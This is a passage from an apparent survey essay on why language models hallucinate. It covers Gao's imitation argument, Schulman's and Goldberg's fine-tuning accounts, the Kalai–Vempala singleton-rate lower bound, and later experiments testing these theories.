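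Suppose a model assigns equal probability to all 365 possible dates for a person's birthday, and the demonstrators know every birthday they are asked about. The probability that the imitator answers "3 July" is a sum of 365 terms, one for each possible birthday. The term for 3 July is 1 × 1/365, and the others are zero because a demonstrator who knows a different date would not say "3 July". Each date therefore gets a probability of 1/365. "I don't know" gets a probability of zero because the demonstrators always know the answer. The ideal imitator therefore always names a date, and it is wrong 99.7 percent of the time.

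Maximum likelihood training encourages this behavior. If we treat each date as one token, a model that spreads its probability evenly over the 365 dates has a loss of ln 365, or 5.90, on each of these questions. A model that gives half its probability to "I don't know" and splits the rest evenly gives each date only 1/730, so its loss rises to 6.59. This higher loss applies to every example because the demonstrators never abstain.

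The word "miscalibrated" in Gao's title refers to the confidence expressed by the model's wording. The imitator says "3 July" in a confident tone, and the user doesn't see the probability behind it. By the usual definition, the imitator is calibrated, since it gives each date a probability of 1/365 and each date is right that often. Schulman made this point about likelihood training in an interview on the podcast Talk RL, apparently in late 2022. He said that the objective strongly encourages calibration for the next token, and that the open question was whether this carries over to statements many tokens long.

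Demonstrators who sometimes abstain do not solve the problem, because they abstain based on their own knowledge, not the model's. Suppose the demonstrators know 90 percent of the birthdays they are asked about, the model knows 40 percent, and nothing in a question shows whether a demonstrator would know the answer. A model that imitates them perfectly abstains on 10 percent of questions, regardless of whether it knows the answer. For 100 questions, the results are as follows:

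| | Correct answers | Guesses, nearly all wrong | Abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birthdays the model knows (40) | 36 | 0 | 4 |
| Birthdays the model does not know (60) | 0 | 54 | 6 |

A model that answered only when it knew the answer would give 40 correct answers and abstain 60 times. The four abstentions in the first row are the reverse error. Gao also describes this error, which occurs when a model knows more than its demonstrators and so withholds some of what it knows. Gao considers this less dangerous than guessing, and thinks one model could make both errors in different fields.

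In practice, models trained by imitation should do somewhat better than the table suggests. People and models both tend to know less about obscure subjects, so a model can learn that demonstrators often abstain when a name is rare. Some of its abstentions would then shift to questions it can't answer. This would not help with subjects the demonstrators know but the model doesn't.

The argument also applies to missing skills. If using a calculator carries a small penalty, people who are good at mental arithmetic will rarely use one, and a model that is worse at arithmetic will use it just as rarely and make more mistakes. Developers can't easily supply the missing information in the prompt either, because they would have to anticipate everything the demonstrator knew. Gao warns that if they forget something, the model will guess without indicating that anything is missing.

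The "Thursday" headline that Kang and Hashimoto found in 2020 fits the same formula, with the day as the hidden fact. They blamed flawed references, but the demonstrations Gao describes can be entirely true and appropriate. The problem is the difference between what the demonstrator knows and what the model knows, which nobody can find by inspecting the demonstrations alone.

Gao did not predict hallucination itself, since the post says that the problem "definitely happens in GPT-2/3 currently" and cites papers on it. But the formula is less likely to have been tailored to known results than a verbal explanation would be, because it has no adjustable parts and Ortega and colleagues had already used it for another purpose. Whether real models come close to ideal imitators needs to be tested.

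### Schulman on fine-tuning and stored facts

Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, tied hallucination to one stage of training in a talk at Berkeley on 19 April 2023. According to the news site The Decoder, he divided hallucinations into two kinds. In the first, the model continues a pattern when it should break off, by failing to express uncertainty, failing to challenge a false premise, or continuing an earlier mistake. In the second, it guesses wrong. Continuing an earlier mistake closely resembles what Ortega and colleagues call self-delusion.

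Schulman pictured the base model as holding a kind of knowledge graph, a network of facts from its training text, and fine-tuning as teaching it a function that turns those facts into answers. If a fine-tuning example asks for the genre of *Star Wars* and gives the answer "sci-fi", the model already has the fact and learns only to report it. Another example might ask for the name of the film about Han Solo and give the answer *Solo*. If the base model has no record of that film, it can't look up the answer, so the example teaches it to answer without having the fact.

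A small calculation shows why maximum likelihood would favor that lesson. Suppose the fine-tuning data contain 100 birthday questions and the base model knows the answers to 70. It could learn to abstain on the other 30, leaving a probability of one in a million for any particular date, or to name a date at random. Both rules do equally well on the 70 known birthdays. On each of the other 30, abstaining has a loss of 13.8 and guessing has a loss of 5.9, so training favors guessing.

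If the developers replace the 30 unknown answers with "I don't know", the abstaining rule has almost no loss, so training favors it. If they delete the 30 questions, the remaining data favor neither rule, and the model's behavior on unknown birthdays depends on its earlier training and how it generalizes. Gao's version gives less reason to expect deletion to help, since the remaining demonstrators still never abstain. Schulman's version implies that deletion should at least remove one cause of guessing. Experimenters can make both changes, which makes Schulman's version easier to test.

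Developers who want to do either must first find out which questions the model can answer correctly. The people who write or check fine-tuning examples usually can't tell. Schulman thought that models could help, since they seem able to estimate whether they can answer a simple question correctly. He proposed including examples in which the model expresses uncertainty, challenges a premise or admits an error. Imitation could teach the model these forms of response but not when to use them. He expected reinforcement learning to teach that.

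Later experimenters took up this version of the claim. *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (2024) and *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) both cite the talk.

### Goldberg's note and the readers who objected

Within days, Goldberg (2023), in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, repeated Schulman's argument at greater length. He had wondered why reinforcement learning should be better than showing a model good answers. A familiar reason is that a question has many good answers, while supervised training penalizes all but one. He found that unconvincing because supervised training works well in practice. He thought a better reason was that reinforcement learning also gives a model feedback when it is wrong, but Schulman's argument seemed to him stronger than either.

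Goldberg limits the argument to requests for a true answer from the model's own memory. When a user supplies a text and asks for a summary, everything the model needs is in the prompt, and he considers supervised training very effective for this. The argument also leaves out creative requests, because they don't call for facts.

He also describes more fully what can happen when fine-tuning presents an answer the model does not know. The model may memorize the answer, which is harmless but of little use, because developers want it to handle questions outside the training set. Or it may generalize from the example and learn to make things up. Goldberg claims that this argument, unlike the others, "provably holds". That is too strong, because even if every earlier step is sound, only experiments can show how a network divides its learning between memorizing and generalizing.

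Readers raised this weakness in comments below the note. Kastan Day took Schulman to mean small-scale fine-tuning that doesn't change the stored facts. He argued that if developers update all the weights, the network can store the new fact, and fine-tuning is then no different from more pretraining. Another reader pointed out that training on the *Solo* example makes the answer *Solo* more likely next time, which is what the developers want. A third asked how training on true answers could teach a model to lie.

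These objections show that fine-tuning can add facts, but not that this is all it does. A single update may make the model more likely to answer *Solo* to the Han Solo question and also more likely to answer other questions with confident film titles. The first effect is harmless, and the second is the one Schulman feared. Separating them requires testing the model on questions that it doesn't know the answers to and that were not in the fine-tuning data. The comparison with pretraining is an even weaker defense, because Gao's formula also applies to ordinary web text.

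Goldberg's alternative is reinforcement learning. Made-up answers are usually wrong, so a model that gives them will score badly in the long run. He suggests a very high score for a correct answer, a medium-low one for abstaining and a strongly negative one for a wrong answer. Suppose these are 10, 1 and −10. If a model is right with probability *p*, its expected score for answering is 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which exceeds 1 only if *p* is above 0.55. Guessing an unknown birthday scores −9.95 on average, far worse than abstaining. The 2025 grading account concerns the opposite case, in which abstaining scores no higher than a wrong answer.

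The training procedure cannot reward a model for saying "I don't know" if the model never says it. Goldberg therefore suggests starting with some supervised examples of abstention, although he worries that the model may then abstain too often. To save the cost of human judges, he proposes that a second model compare each answer with one written by a person.

### Predictions and early evidence

Before anyone ran a controlled test of this account, Gao predicted that the problem would persist at any scale, even in models with superhuman abilities. In the formula, the guess is part of the distribution that the model is learning, so a larger network that learns the distribution better will reproduce the guess more faithfully. But a larger network also knows more, so its overall rate of hallucination could fall even if Gao's argument is right. If the model in the birthday table knew 80 of the 100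 birthdays instead of 40, its wrong guesses would fall from about 54 to about 18, but it would still guess on 90 percent of the birthdays it did not know. Testing the prediction therefore requires finding the questions that each model cannot answer and measuring how often it guesses on those. The better trivia scores that Lin and colleagues found for larger models don't measure this, since those models may simply have known more of the answers.

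Developers at the time were fine-tuning small, openly available models on ChatGPT's output, a method associated with a model called Alpaca. These small models store fewer facts than ChatGPT, so many of the answers they are trained on contain facts they lack. Schulman predicted that such a model would learn to follow instructions but also to hallucinate more. Goldberg added that it might learn to abstain on questions it could have answered, because ChatGPT had abstained on them.

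Training a small model on ChatGPT's answers is a better test than comparing human-written answers from different sources, because an experimenter can question both models to find out which facts each has learned. The useful comparison is between two copies of the same small model, one trained on ChatGPT's answers and the other on answers it had already learned. Showing that the small model hallucinates more than ChatGPT would not be enough, since it has learned fewer facts to begin with.

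OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT paper, which Schulman co-wrote, seemed to contradict this claim. Emin Orhan, a reader of Goldberg's note, pointed to a chart in the paper that compared hallucination at different stages of training. Models with supervised fine-tuning hallucinated less than both the base models and the models that had gone on to reinforcement learning. If supervised training teaches models to make things up and reinforcement learning corrects this, one would expect the supervised models to hallucinate more than both. Orhan called the arguments for the new view "very handwavy" and asked for experiments.

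Another reader replied that the chart averages over models of different sizes, and that the supervised model hallucinated less than the reinforcement-learning model only at the largest size, 175 billion parameters, where the difference was small. The reader also said that the reinforcement-learning models were better at attempting the right task and following explicit constraints, and counted failures at either as hallucinations. But a model that ignores a word limit has not stated a falsehood, so this part of the reply does not answer the objection.

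Goldberg's division of requests gives a better reply. He expects supervised training to work well when the answer should come from a text in the prompt, so a low rate of invention would count against him only if the model were answering from memory. The comparison with the base model is also weaker evidence against him than it seems. Supervised fine-tuning has several effects, including teaching the model to answer the question instead of rambling, and it could reduce hallucination overall even if the unknown answers in the data increase it. The higher rate after reinforcement learning is harder to reconcile with his account. At the least, it shows that reinforcement learning from human preferences does not reliably remove hallucination.

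Schulman's remedy also requires models to have some usable sign of what they know, because no reward can teach a model to abstain at the right times if it can't recognize them. Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had given an encouraging answer in the title of a 2022 paper, *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Schulman cited it in the Talk RL interview, along with work on getting models to express uncertainty in words, but he was more guarded. He thought that models recognize simple facts at the core of their knowledge, and that developers can train them to recognize that they lack current news, but that they have a hard time with facts at the edge of what they know. Under the imitation account, guessing should be most common at that edge, where the remedy is weakest.

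Gao had also predicted that reinforcement learning would encourage calibration, because an agent that is consistently too confident or not confident enough earns less reward. The GPT-4 plots of March 2023 seem to contradict this, since they show worse calibration after reinforcement learning. The model was well calibrated before that stage, which agrees with what Schulman had said about likelihood training in the interview, although as an OpenAI researcher he may already have known of similar results.

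The usual reply is that GPT-4's reward came from human preferences and did not score calibration. People can prefer a confident answer without knowing whether it is right. The Decoder reports that Schulman described the same weakness in OpenAI's method in his talk. The reward model learned from comparisons which of two answers people would prefer, but little about how much better it was. When a model should abstain depends on the size of that difference. If a correct answer scores 10 and a wrong one scores −10, a model should answer only above 95 percent confidence when abstaining scores 9, but above 5 percent when abstaining scores −9. Both sets of scores rank the three outcomes in the same order. People who compare long answers also miss errors, such as a single mistake in a hundred lines of code.

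Another reason not to read too much into the plots is that even a reward that is always accurate can spoil the calibration of a model's token probabilities. Suppose a model takes option A to be right with probability 0.6 and option B with probability 0.4, and gets a reward of 1 for a right answer. If it chooses A with probability *p*, its expected reward is 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is highest when *p* is 1. Training will push it to choose A every time, and its probability for A will then overstate its chance of being right. After reinforcement learning, the probabilities reflect which answer gets the most reward and need not reflect how likely the answer is to be true. Gao was concerned with whether a model acts and speaks with suitable confidence, which token probabilities alone don't show.

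These replies defend a narrower version of the prediction, that reinforcement learning should improve expressed confidence when the reward penalizes confident errors heavily enough. Gao had allowed for this in 2021, more than a year before the plots, when he warned that good reward functions are hard to make and that models exploit bad ones. He also wrote in that post that a model trained first by imitation and then by reinforcement could have the problems of either method, both or neither, which no result from such a model could contradict. Schulman's explanation of the weak reward is more specific, but he gave it a month after OpenAI published the plots, so it doesn't count as a prediction of them.

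## 2023 to 2026: a lower bound on hallucination from pretraining, and its tests

Gao's formula describes what an ideal imitator does with a fact it lacks, but not how many facts a model will lack. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024, first circulated in November 2023), Kalai and Vempala showed how to estimate that number from the training text. They proved that a calibrated base model will state falsehoods even if all its training text is true. Its hallucination rate will be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. They call this share the monofact rate, and the 2025 paper calls it the singleton rate.

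### Estimating what the training text left out

Alan Turing devised the Good-Turing estimate, and the statistician I. J. Good published it in 1953. Suppose a training text contains ten statements of people's birthdays. Four give Einstein's, three give Marie Curie's, and the other three are about people who appear only once, so the singleton rate is 3/10. The estimated chance that the next birthday statement is about someone new is therefore 30 percent.

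This is because a statement picked at random from the ten is missing from the other nine only if it is a singleton, which happens 3 times in 10. Ten statements should cover an eleventh about as well as nine cover a tenth, so the eleventh should be new about 30 percent of the time.

The estimate works for any distribution of facts, as long as the statements are drawn independently from it. With 99 percent probability, it is within about 6 percentage points of the true value for 10,000 statements and about 0.6 for a million. A larger text need not have a lower singleton rate. Kalai and Vempala point out that under the power laws common in such data, a constant fraction of items often appears exactly once however large the dataset grows.

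### From unseen facts to false statements

The theorem covers arbitrary facts, which nobody can work out from other facts. Kalai and Vempala give the example of Alexa Wilkins having a tuna sandwich for lunch at a particular restaurant last Tuesday. The theorem doesn't cover systematic facts such as 572 < 120523, because a model can learn the rule behind them. Kalai and Vempala also assume ideal conditions, in which every training document is true and contains at most one fact, and the model writes without a prompt.

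They define calibration for whole statements instead of tokens. Statements that the model generates with equal probability form a group, and the model is calibrated if each group makes up the same share of real text as of the model's output. Suppose a model gives each of 1,000 statements a probability of 0.0001, so this group makes up 10 percent of its output. If the group also makes up 10 percent of real text, the model is calibrated on it. This can happen even if only 50 of the statements are true, with each making up 0.2 percent of real text. The calibrated model would then produce one of the 950 false statements 9.5 percent of the time.

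In the birthday example, about 30 percent of future statements will be about people missing from the training text, so about 30 percent of a calibrated model's output must be statements it was not trained on. The two shares could differ if the model gave seen and unseen statements the same probability, but there are too few seen facts for this to matter. Nearly all unseen statements are false, and the model can't distinguish the true ones, so nearly all of that 30 percent is hallucination.

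A model can avoid this only by being miscalibrated. For instance, a model that only repeats its training text never states a falsehood, but it gives zero probability to statements that make up 30 percent of real text.

With 99 percent probability, the full inequality is

hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − miscalibration − 300 × (facts ÷ falsehoods) − 7/√n,

where *n* is the number of training documents and the ratio compares the number of true statements of the relevant kind with the number of plausible false ones. If half of all posts about people's lunches are singletons, a calibrated model should make up about half the lunches it writes about.

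Kalai and Vempala also show that calibration alone does not imply a much higher minimum hallucination rate. For example, a program could output a random training fact 70 percent of the time and a random unseen statement 30 percent of the time. It would be useless as a language model, but it would be almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinate at most 30 percent of the time.

The lower bound does not depend on generating text one word at a time, so it does not rely on exposure bias. The log-probability of a document is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so training a model to predict tokens has the same objective as training it to predict whole documents. The bound also applies to models of any ability, and Kalai and Vempala expect even a superintelligent model to hallucinate if its goal is to predict text. Gao reached a similar conclusion in 2021.

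### Using a language model to recognize valid statements

The 2023 theorem did not cover prompts or abstention. Kalai and colleagues added both in 2025 by comparing the task of generating valid statements with that of recognizing them.

The recognition task is a test with the question "Is this valid?" Half the test items come from the training text, which is all true, and half are errors picked evenly from all plausible errors. Any language model can take this test. If there are E possible errors, the model's answer is "valid" whenever it gives the item a probability above 1/E. In the version without prompts, the model's rate of error when generating text then satisfies

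generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − V/E − δ,

where V is the number of valid statements. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the difference between the share of the model's own output that lies above the threshold and the share of training text that does.

The proof treats the two kinds of classification mistake separately. A false statement above the threshold is wrongly classified as valid. The model generates it with probability above 1/E, more than twice its 1/(2E) share of the test. A true statement below the threshold is wrongly classified as invalid. Suppose such statements make up 20 percent of the training text. If the model is calibrated, 20 percent of its output also lies below the threshold. True statements can account for very little of that output, since there are only V of them and each has a probability of at most 1/E, so the rest must be errors.

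For a single person whose birthday the model does not know, the inequality is almost exact. There are 364 wrong dates and one right one, and the model gives each a probability of 1/365. This is below the threshold of 1/364, so the classifier rejects every date. Its only mistake is rejecting the true date, which makes up half the test, so its error is one half. The inequality then gives a generation error of at least 1 − 1/364, or 99.725 percent. The actual error is 364/365, or 99.726 percent.

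If the model always answers "I don't know" instead, it makes no errors. But when the training text always gives a date, all of the model's output lies above the threshold and none of the training text does. The miscalibration term is then 1, which brings the lower bound on the error rate to zero or below.

Training by maximum likelihood discourages this kind of miscalibration. Suppose 70 percent of a model's output lies above the threshold, compared with 60 percent of the training text, so δ is 0.10. Multiply the probability of everything above the threshold by a factor *s*, and rescale so that the probabilities still sum to 1. Apart from a constant, the cross-entropy loss is

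−0.6 ln *s* + ln(0.3 + 0.7*s*).

At *s* = 1 the slope of the loss is −0.6 + 0.7 = 0.10, which equals δ, so reducing *s* slightly lowers the loss. The minimum is at *s* = 0.64, where the two shares match and the loss is 0.023 lower than at *s* = 1. Whenever δ is not zero, some adjustment of this kind would reduce the loss. If the network can make such adjustments and training finds them, δ ends up small. This argument concerns only one threshold, so it needs much less than full calibration.

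The comparison with classification also covers errors unrelated to rare facts. A trigram model predicts each word from the previous two, so it can't use a pronoun from earlier in the sentence to choose between "her mind" and "his mind" after "completely out of". If these are the only possible continuations and are equally common, the model will be wrong at least half the time, however much text it is trained on. Kalai and colleagues put DeepSeek-V3's miscounting of letters in "DEEPSEEK" in the same category. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 counts letters reliably by spelling the word out, which suggests that DeepSeek-V3 was a poor model for the task, not that it lacked information.

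Because the inequality is general, it only relates one unknown error rate to another. It gives a number only where someone can work out how well the best possible classifier would do, as they can for arbitrary facts.

### The bound for birthdays

Theorem 2 of the 2025 preprint assumes that each question has one correct answer, chosen at random from a fixed set and independently of all other answers. For each question, the training text either gives that answer or abstains. A singleton is a question that the training text answers exactly once, not counting abstentions. With 99 percent probability, for any training method,

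hallucination rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ,

where E is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question and N is the number of training examples.

A model's output can't depend on answers missing from its training data, so the proof can treat those answers as if they were picked at random after training. Whatever the model does, its classification error on each of those questions then averages one half, so its total error is about half the probability of unseen answers. The singleton rate estimates that probability, and the factor of 2 in the earlier inequality cancels the half.

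For birthdays, with a singleton rate of 0.20 and 364 wrong dates, 2/E is 0.005. The rest depends on the amount of training data.

| Training examples (N) | Sample-size term | Lower bound before subtracting δ |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.90 | −0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 million | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| 10 billion | 0.002 | 0.19 |

The bound is negative with 10,000 examples, so it rules nothing out, and becomes positive at about 330,000. With 100 million, a model with δ = 0 must give a false birthday at least 18 percent of the time, and one with δ = 0.05 at least 13 percent. The theorem shows that a calibrated model trained on 100 million examples can keep its rate of false birthdays to about 20 percent, so the lower bound is close to the best possible. The version published in *Nature* in 2026, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, has the same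 lower bound in its supplement, which also proves that this model is calibrated at every threshold, not just one.

The 2023 inequality gives no useful result for birthdays. With one true date for every 364 false ones, the third term is 300/364, or 0.82, so the bound can be positive only if the singleton rate exceeds 82 percent. The theorem suits facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as the lunches. For those facts it works with much less data, because its sample-size term is only 0.07 at 10,000 documents.

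### Film facts and invented biographies

The relation went untested for more than a year, until Miao and Kearns (2025) ran the first experiments on it in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*. They circulated the paper in February 2025 and published it in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* a year later. To control the singleton rate, they repeated each fact a random number of times before sampling the training data. They drew the repetition counts from a Pareto distribution, in which a few facts appear very often and most appear rarely. Changing the shape of the distribution changes how many facts are singletons.

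Miao and Kearns's simplest models were bigram models, which generate each item based only on the one before it. Each training example listed an actor, a co-star, a film, its director, its genre and its year, taken from the film database IMDb. A bigram model hallucinates by combining parts of different entries. For example, it might correctly name an actor in *Dune: Part Two* and then follow the title with Christopher Nolan, who did not direct it. Miao and Kearns trained each model on 10,000 examples and had it generate 10,000 more.

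Hallucination rose roughly linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent as the singleton rate went from 0 to 100 percent. A perfectly calibrated model would have hallucinated about twice as much, but the inequality can still hold because miscalibration can account for the difference. If the ratio of facts to falsehoods is negligible, 50 percent hallucination at a singleton rate of 100 percent requires miscalibration of at least about 0.44. Miao and Kearns found that miscalibration rose with the singleton rate, which is consistent with the inequality, but they used the inequality as a guide and did not check it strictly. When they tried to fit exact coefficients for the singleton rate and miscalibration, these varied considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data.

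They then fine-tuned four small pretrained models, two from Google's T5 family and two from OpenAI's GPT-2 family. The training data came from 10,000 invented biographies, each giving a name, birth date, hometown, college, major, job title and employer. Because the people did not exist, these facts could not have been in the pretraining data. Singleton rates ranged from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. Models trained on data with fewer singletons learned faster, recalled facts more accurately and hallucinated less.

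In a second intervention, Miao and Kearns left the singleton rate unchanged and deliberately made the models miscalibrated by repeating a small, randomly chosen part of the training data, a method they call selective upweighting. With a singleton rate of 27.65 percent, they trained the smaller T5 model normally for two-thirds of the run and then repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times. Miscalibration rose, and hallucination fell by roughly 40 percent. Accuracy on direct questions stayed about the same, while a model trained without the repetition kept slowly improving.

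Copying examples lowers the singleton rate if we count again. If 500 of the 10,000 examples are copied so that each appears ten times, there are 14,500 examples, and about 18 percent of them are singletons. But copies are not independent draws, so they provide no new information about unseen facts, and the original 27.65 percent is still the right estimate. The same problem affects real training text because developers remove duplicates before pretraining, so a count of singletons may overstate how much is missing.

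The 40 percent figure does not apply to the GPT-2 models, which hallucinated more after late repetition. Repetition at the start of training reduced their hallucination by 8 to 10 percent but had almost no effect on the T5 models. Repeating examples at both stages helped neither family. The GPT-2 models are closer to today's chatbots, most of which are also decoder-only.

The statistical evidence for the reduction is also somewhat unclear. Miao and Kearns report in their introduction that upweighting significantly reduced hallucination in 6 of 8 configurations (*p* < 0.01). But the significance test described in the main text compares miscalibration across groups of statements before and after the repetition. It therefore shows that repetition changed the models' calibration, as intended, but not that it reduced hallucination.

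Even a clear reduction in hallucination would support the theorem less than the results on singleton rates do. The inequality sets a minimum hallucination rate, and more miscalibration lowers that minimum, but the actual rate need not fall. A model can be badly miscalibrated and still hallucinate constantly, for example by giving high probability to a few falsehoods. The late-repetition result for GPT-2 therefore doesn't contradict the theorem, and the theorem allows the T5 result but does not require it. Miao and Kearns's own explanation is that repetition makes the model favor facts it is already confident about and draw less often on uncertain ones. They warn that such a model may keep bringing up the repeated facts.

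Miao and Kearns measured miscalibration using the true frequencies, which they knew because they had created the data. The true frequencies are unknown for real text, so they also derived a version of the inequality that uses frequencies in the training sample. This version could allow a test on a real base model, but they did not run one. Although the theorem describes pretraining, no model in their experiments was pretrained with a controlled singleton rate. Fine-tuning is a reasonable substitute because it uses the same loss, but the networks had already learned from large amounts of other text.

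The journal names Kalai and Vempala as the two reviewers of Miao and Kearns's paper, which also thanks them for helpful discussions. They were well placed to check that the experiments matched their theorem, but they also had an interest in seeing it confirmed, so replication by an unconnected team matters more than usual.

### Singletons and scientific discovery

*Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues, 2026), by a team based mainly at Johns Hopkins University, provides a partial replication while addressing a different question. Its starting point is that a discovery, like a hallucination, is a statement that the training text does not contain. Under the 2023 assumptions, a model would almost never make a discovery, because every unseen statement is equally likely to be true and almost all are false. The team replaces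 the assumption of equal likelihood for a limited set of statements that the training data makes plausible but does not show to be true or false, which they call the frontier.

If every candidate has a 0.5 probability of being true, the model should make one discovery for every hallucination on the frontier. If the probability is 0.1, it should make one discovery for every nine hallucinations. The singleton rate roughly determines how much of the model's output is new, and these probabilities determine how much of the new output on the frontier is true.

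In the main experiment, the researchers fine-tuned two openly available models, gpt-oss-20b and gemma-3-12b-it, to propose chemical formulas with specified properties. They trained the models on a November 2024 copy of a materials database and tested them on formulas that first appeared in a September 2025 copy. An output counted as a discovery if it was exactly the right formula. A singleton was a training example whose combination of elements occurred only once, with water and hydrogen peroxide counting as the same combination. Discoveries rose steadily with the singleton rate in both models, and also in a second task involving edits to DNA sequences.

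As the singleton rate rose, gpt-oss-20b produced more unseen formulas, and both discoveries and hallucinations increased. This result comes from one model, tested on held-out materials from the same database copy as its training data. It agrees with Miao and Kearns's finding in a much larger model trained on real data.

However, the match with the theorem is loose. The singletons are combinations of elements, not facts, and they are singletons only in the fine-tuning data. Many of these materials may have appeared in the models' pretraining data. Uzunoglu and colleagues also acknowledge that requiring an exact match may deny credit to other formulas that meet the specification, and some of those could be counted as hallucinations.

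When the number of examples is fixed, raising the singleton rate usually also raises the number of distinct facts. Miao and Kearns's design has this problem, so their models may have hallucinated more partly because they had more to learn. Uzunoglu and colleagues separated the two factors by holding the number of combinations at 5,000 and the number of examples at 10,000. At a singleton rate of zero, each combination appeared twice. At 40 percent, 4,000 combinations appeared once and the other 1,000 appeared six times each. Discoveries still increased with the singleton rate, but nobody has published the same control for hallucination.

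The other experiment repeated the training data for three or five passes in the second stage of fine-tuning. Repetition did not change the singleton rate of the original data, but calibration error now grew with that rate, and the increase in discoveries disappeared. The theory predicts that miscalibration can weaken the relation in this way.

### Assumptions and limits

The assumption most open to challenge is that unseen facts are arbitrary. In the strict form of the 2023 theorem, the training text must leave every unseen statement equally likely to be true. Real facts are rarely so unpredictable. Kalai and Vempala say that if someone eats the same lunch every day, a model could learn the habit and hallucinate less. A weaker form of the theorem allows some statements to be likelier than others, but its bound gets looser as the differences grow. Facts also overlap. A model that has learned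 that Wilkins had lunch at the restaurant on Tuesday isn't guessing when it says she has eaten there. Birthdays fit the assumption unusually well, because almost nothing else about a person helps to predict the date.

The ideal conditions do not always favor the model. Kalai and Vempala concede that documents containing several facts might make hallucination less likely, in which case their bounds would not apply. Errors in the training text would make it more likely, as would prompts that differ from the training text, such as a question about people who never existed.

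The theorem also does not cover most of the fabrication that researchers reported before 2021. When a model summarizes an article or translates a sentence, the source is in the prompt, so checking the output against it would in principle catch the fabrication. Kalai and Vempala therefore see no clear statistical reason why such hallucinations must occur. Their account mostly concerns different errors from the earlier ones, which were based on exposure bias and flawed references.

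More seriously, the bound applies only to calibrated models, and developers can give up calibration after pretraining. Kalai and colleagues reject the popular conclusion that hallucination is inevitable. They describe a system that answers questions using a question-and-answer database and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates but is badly miscalibrated as a model of text. The bound therefore can't explain why chatbots still hallucinate after training intended to stop them. Kalai and colleagues use the grading account to explain that.

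Invented references were among the most notorious hallucinations of 2023, when a court fined lawyers $5,000 after they cited cases that a chatbot had made up. Yet Kalai and Vempala say that the singleton rate for books and articles should be low, because even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' websites and in several indexes. Their theorem therefore gives no statistical reason for a base model to invent references, and they suggest that the model may instead lack the capacity to store so many titles. The 2025 inequality allows for this, since a model that can't store titles will also be bad at recognizing real ones, but it gives no figure for references unless someone separately measures how bad the model is at recognizing them.

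Invented references are consistent with the theorem, because a lower bound allows any higher rate. To contradict it, an experimenter would need a well-calibrated model that rarely hallucinates about arbitrary facts despite a high singleton rate and plenty of training data. The proof rules out such a model if the theorem's assumptions hold, so finding one would show that those assumptions fail for real text. The experiments so far have looked for the expected trend but have not searched for such a model.

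### What researchers knew when the theorem appeared

Hallucination was already widely reported when Kalai and Vempala set out to explain it, so its existence is accommodated evidence. GPT-4's poorer calibration after reinforcement learning is also accommodated evidence, because it was already public when they presented it as something their model suggests. They also say their theory explains why modern models hallucinate more than trigram models, which mostly wrote gibberish, but this difference was already well known.

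The dependence on the singleton rate is a better candidate for a prediction, but researchers already knew part of it. Uzunoglu and colleagues cite a 2023 paper by Kandpal and others for the point that models recall rarely mentioned facts unreliably. Kalai and colleagues include rare training examples in their list of suspected causes and cite a paper from August 2023, three months before the theorem. Anyone who had read this work could have guessed that data with more rare facts would produce more errors.

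The theorem goes beyond the earlier finding that models often answer questions about rare facts incorrectly. It concerns how often a model produces falsehoods when it is free to state only facts it has learned, and it gives a minimum rate based on a count of the training text. Kalai and Vempala did not need the earlier findings to derive this rate, because the singleton rate enters the proof through Good's 1953 result about sampling. On Worrall's view, the dependence of hallucination on the singleton rate is therefore use-novel, even though its direction was no surprise. Miao and Kearns's measurements are also novel by the temporal standard, since they came more than a year later and from a different team.

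Those measurements confirm the direction of the relation, but not yet the special role of facts that appear exactly once. Changing the shape of a Pareto distribution also changes how many facts appear two or three times, so a rule based on rarity in general would have predicted a similar rise. A sharper test would hold the overall rarity of facts steady and vary only the number that appear exactly once. The theorem also implies that one base model should have a different minimum hallucination rate for each kind of fact, depending on how often facts of that kind appear only once. Checking this would require counting birthdays, lunches and book titles in a real pretraining corpus and comparing the counts with how often the base model makes up each kind of fact.

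## 2024 to 2026: experiments on fine-tuning with facts the model does not know

Experimenters can test the imitation account through fine-tuning alone, without knowing what the pretraining text contained. They question the base model to find which facts it lacks, change what the fine-tuning examples teach about those facts, and check whether the fine-tuned model makes up more or fewer answers. This work began in late 2023 and revealed two kinds of harm, only one of which Gao and Schulman had predicted.

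### The first controlled test

Seven months after Schulman's talk, Zhang, Diao and colleagues (2023) made a similar argument in *R-Tuning*. They blamed hallucination on fine-tuning that makes a model complete every answer, whether or not it has the knowledge. They have since revised and retitled the paper, so its current wording may date from after November 2023.

In their method, the base model first answers every question in the fine-tuning set. The researchers add "I am sure" to the training example if the answer is right and "I am unsure" if it is wrong. They compared this with ordinary fine-tuning by scoring how well each model's confidence ranked its correct answers above its wrong ones. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, their largest model scored 68.9 with the added phrases and 51.9 without them. Most of the other gaps were smaller, and in one test on topics left out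 of training, ordinary fine-tuning scored higher, 78.1 to 74.6.

The R-Tuning results show that fine-tuning can teach a model to express uncertainty, but not that training on unknown answers causes it to make up facts. R-Tuning keeps the correct answer and adds an expression of doubt after it, so the R-Tuning and ordinary versions of each model learned from the same answers to the same unknown questions. Zhang and colleagues also compared R-Tuning's accuracy on the questions it answered with the ordinary model's accuracy on all questions, so R-Tuning could score higher just by declining the hard ones.

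*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, which Katie Kang and colleagues circulated in March 2024, seems to be the first paper to isolate the suspected cause experimentally. They changed only the training signal for questions unfamiliar to the base model.

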